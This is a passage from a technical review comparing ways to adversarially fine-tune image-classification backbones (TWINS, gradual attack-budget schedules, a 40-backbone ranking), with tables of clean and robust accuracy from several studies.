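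Across five data sets, TWINS raised average clean accuracy by 2.18 points and robust accuracy by 1.21 points over ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. Part of the benefit comes from less overfitting. Between the best epoch and the last, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 1.6 points on average with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning and by 0.4 with TWINS. At the best epoch, TWINS leads by 0.6 points on average and is slightly behind on Caltech-256 and Dogs, so early stopping would achieve much of the same gain in robust accuracy.

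Liu and colleagues also tried two stronger ways to preserve robustness: penalising changes to the backbone's features (as Shafahi and colleagues had done in ordinary fine-tuning) and continuing to train on ImageNet images. Neither improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 or Caltech-256. TWINS doesn't apply directly to ConvNeXt, ViT or Swin, because their layer normalisation stores no statistics about the training data.

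### A larger budget or another data set

Starting from a released robust model also shortens training for a larger perturbation budget. Singh and colleagues moved their ImageNet models from 4/255 to 8/255 in 25 epochs, whereas the XCiT models they compare with trained from scratch for 110. Their ConvNeXt-T has less than a third of the XCiT-L's parameters, but it was slightly more robust at 8/255 (29.6%), with clean accuracy of 68.6% against 69.2%. The ConvNeXt-B had already trained for 50 epochs at 4/255, but someone who downloads the weights does not have to repeat them.

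They then adversarially fine-tuned the 8/255 models on three other data sets for 20 epochs. These are the clean and AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255:

| Backbone | Flowers (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S | 82.9 / 47.9 | 67.3 / 32.2 | 90.1 / 56.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 80.4 / 50.9 | 72.3 / 32.3 | 92.7 / 56.0 |
| XCiT-L | Not reported | 70.8 / 35.1 | 91.7 / 57.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.0 / 54.8 | 74.8 / 34.2 | 93.6 / 58.2 |

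On ImageNet, each ConvNeXt is about 4.5 points more robust than the XCiT of the corresponding size. On the CIFAR data sets, the two are within a point of each other in robustness, although ConvNeXt's clean accuracy is two to five points higher. On Flowers, ConvNeXt-T is three points more robust. No runs started from a standard backbone, so these results can help in choosing between robust backbones but don't measure how much better or worse a robust backbone is than a standard one as a starting point.

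### When a standard start fails

The TWINS and RoLI papers both conclude that robust pretraining is necessary. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, show that much of the problem with starting from a standard backbone lies in the fine-tuning procedure. They tested six standard backbones: a ViT-B, a Swin-B, a ConvNeXt-B, a ResNet-50, and CLIP versions of the ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B. The five tasks were Aircraft, Caltech-256, Cars, CUB and Dogs. Each run lasted 50 epochs and used seven steps of APGD to create the adversarial training examples.

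With a fixed ε, clean accuracy was often far below that of ordinary fine-tuning, which the paper calls suboptimal transfer. Even an ε of 1/255 could lower it by as much as 14%. At ε = 4/255, average clean accuracy was 65.4% on Caltech-256 but 6.4% on Aircraft.

The models start learning the task too late. Without an attack, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. With the attack fixed at 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256, about epoch 25 on Cars, and past epoch 30 on Aircraft. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9 in absolute value.

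### Raising ε gradually

Their remedy is to begin with ordinary fine-tuning and then raise the budget in a straight line. In epoch t, with a target budget of ε_goal, the attack's budget is

ε(t) = 0, if t < T₁

ε(t) = ε_goal · (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁), if T₁ ≤ t < T₂

ε(t) = ε_goal, if t ≥ T₂

Ngnawé and colleagues set T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. With a target of 4/255, the budget in epoch 20 is therefore 8/25 of the target, or 1.28/255. They chose both values from the Swin-B on Aircraft, the worst case in their first experiments. Without an attack, its validation accuracy had reached 90% of its final value by epoch 11, so they started the attack just after that. With a fixed ε, learning began around epoch 37 on average, so they kept the attack below full strength until then. They used the same two values for all the other backbones and tasks.

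They ran AutoAttack only on the Swin-B, for two tasks. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Task and budget | Fixed ε (%) | Gradual ε (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 4/255 | 7.7 / 3.3 | 73.8 / 31.4 |
| Aircraft, 8/255 | 4.2 / 0.8 | 69.2 / 21.5 |
| Cars, 4/255 | 60.2 / 29.9 | 84.7 / 42.0 |
| Cars, 8/255 | 6.5 / 2.4 | 78.0 / 22.9 |

Robust accuracy for the other models comes from ten-step APGD, which gave values only 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than AutoAttack in the four runs with a gradual ε. The gradual schedule improved clean accuracy in every combination of backbone and task. It improved robust accuracy in 21 of 30 combinations at 4/255 and 27 of 30 at 8/255. The exceptions for robust accuracy were all on Caltech-256, CUB and Dogs, where a fixed ε does less harm.

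The attack strength needs to rise gradually. When it jumped from zero to 4/255 at epoch 12 for the Swin-B on Cars, the model's clean accuracy ended at 1.9%. Moving the change points to epochs 5 and 25 raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 48.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.7% to 81.1%, so someone who cares most about robustness may want an earlier rise.

### Does the schedule make up for a standard start?

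Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned robust backbones from ARES on three of the tasks. These are the results for ConvNeXt-B at 4/255, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under APGD second:

| Starting backbone | ε in fine-tuning | Aircraft (%) | Caltech-256 (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ImageNet-22K then 1K | Fixed | 7.6 / 4.5 | 83.3 / 61.5 | 69.6 / 43.2 |
| Standard, ImageNet-22K then 1K | Gradual | 78.4 / 38.0 | 89.4 / 61.5 | 88.9 / 57.7 |
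| CLIP, two billion web images | Fixed | 3.1 / 2.5 | 61.8 / 42.1 | 2.8 / 1.6 |
| CLIP, two billion web images | Gradual | 81.7 / 50.7 | 81.2 / 52.7 | 90.9 / 74.1 |
| Robust, ImageNet-1K | Fixed | 78.3 / 62.0 | 85.2 / 67.1 | 86.1 / 68.4 |
| Robust, ImageNet-1K | Gradual | 80.2 / 49.7 | 87.9 / 66.9 | 88.4 / 63.9 |

With the schedule, the standard ImageNet backbone matches or beats the robust one in clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is still 6 to 24 points lower. The gap is wider for networks whose standard version was trained only on ImageNet-1K. On Aircraft, a standard ResNet-50 with the schedule reached 53.1% clean and 11.1% robust accuracy, while a robust one with a fixed ε reached 63.1% and 41.8%.

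A robust backbone generally doesn't need the schedule that gradually raises ε. In the table, the schedule improves its clean accuracy by two to three points but lowers its robust accuracy by up to 12 points.

Cars is the clear exception to the advantage of a robust start, because CLIP backbones do better there. The CLIP ConvNeXt beats the robust one by about five points on both measures, and the CLIP ViT-B ends up more robust than the ViT-B that started out robust (58.6% against 49.3%). Captioned web images probably include many named car models, whereas ImageNet has only broad categories of car. On Caltech-256, whose everyday objects are closer to ImageNet's, the CLIP ConvNeXt does worse than the other two.

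Ngnawé and colleagues prefer to judge models by expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. The schedule raises this score for every standard backbone and task. But the average weights weak attacks heavily, so robust accuracy at the full budget is more relevant to someone who expects attackers to use all of it.

### Forty backbones in one ranking

Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, ran a much broader comparison of 40 backbones with 5 to 90 million parameters, five of them robust. They adversarially fine-tuned each backbone at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on six small data sets (Aircraft, Caltech-101, Cars, Flowers, Pets and a set of satellite images). They tried training all weights for 50 epochs, all weights for 5 epochs, and only the output layer for 50 epochs. They also compared the usual adversarial loss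 with TRADES.

The study tested every model under five conditions: clean images, common corruptions, and AutoAttack with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets. It ranked the 80 combinations of backbone and loss under each condition on each of six data sets, giving 30 rankings. A combination's Borda score is the total number of places it finished above last across those rankings.

| Fine-tuning | Place of the best robust backbone | Best average accuracy over all data sets and conditions |
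|---|---|---|
| All weights, 5 epochs | 1st (also 2nd and 3rd) | About 41% |
| Output layer only, 50 epochs | 1st (also 2nd and 3rd) | About 43% |
| All weights, 50 epochs | 9th | 66% |

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a standard ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-22K and fine-tuned with TRADES ranked first. CoAtNet-2, which mixes convolution and attention, ranked second and third, and a CLIP-style ConvNeXt-B ranked fourth.

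The ranking that put robust backbones ninth covers five conditions, and ℓ∞ robust accuracy is only one of them, so they may have placed differently on that measure alone. There were also seven times as many standard backbones as robust ones, which gave the standard ones more chances to come first. But the ranking also counts resistance to unfamiliar attacks and corruptions, which many users need.

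Heuillet and colleagues recommend training only the output layer as a quick way to predict which combinations will do well after full fine-tuning. This is a poor test for choosing between robust and standard backbones, because the robust ones come first when only the output layer is trained but drop to ninth or lower after full fine-tuning.

They also suggest fine-tuning a robust backbone with a different loss from the one used to pretrain it, because the best robust result on five of the six data sets involved such a switch. All five robust backbones had been pretrained with the usual adversarial loss, so switching always meant using TRADES, which did better overall anyway. Even if the two losses were equally good, TRADES would win on at least five of six data sets about 11% of the time.

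### Which conclusion holds where

| Study | Budget in training | Training images per task | Backbone parameters | Pretraining of the standard backbones | Better start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 8/255, fixed | Tens of thousands in the direct comparison | About 90 million | ImageNet-1K or CLIP | Robust |
| Heuillet and colleagues, 5 epochs or output layer only | 4/255, fixed | Roughly 2,000 to 8,000 | 5 to 90 million | ImageNet-1K to two billion web images | Robust |
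| Heuillet and colleagues, 50 epochs | 4/255, fixed | Roughly 2,000 to 8,000 | 5 to 90 million | ImageNet-1K to two billion web images | Standard, over all five conditions |
| Ngnawé and colleagues | 4/255 and 8/255, fixed or gradual | Thousands to tens of thousands | 25 to 90 million | ImageNet-1K to two billion web images | Robust for robust accuracy, except against CLIP on Cars |

Data set size alone does not explain the disagreement, since standard backbones do best in the study with the smallest data sets. The perturbation budget matters more. At 8/255, training from a standard backbone with a fixed ε nearly always fails on the harder tasks, so the case for starting from a robust backbone is strongest there.

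The loss probably matters too. In Ngnawé and colleagues' study, a standard ConvNeXt-B failed on Aircraft at a fixed 4/255, yet a very similar model ranked first in Heuillet and colleagues' study at the same budget. The second model used TRADES, whose clean-image term lets the model learn the task from the first epoch, much as the schedule does. Heuillet and colleagues also tuned separate learning rates for the backbone and the output layer. Neither study isolates the effects of these differences.

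Hua and colleagues' negative result for CLIP has a similar explanation. They used a fixed ε of 8/255, and CLIP backbones also did very badly with a fixed ε in the later experiments. With a gradual ε, the CLIP ConvNeXt had the highest average robust accuracy of the six standard backbones at both budgets.

A standard backbone pretrained on far more data usually gives lower robust accuracy, but it can offer higher clean accuracy, coverage of categories that ImageNet barely includes, and better average results over several kinds of attack and corruption. These benefits require a long fine-tuning run and a suitable loss or schedule. Standard backbones also come in more sizes. Salman and colleagues trained robust networks small enough for phones at an ℓ2 budget of 3, which Heuillet and colleagues overlook when they say that no small robust backbones exist, but there are no robust versions of modern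 small architectures.

The released AdvXL models combine web-scale data with adversarial pretraining, and none of these studies used them as a starting point.
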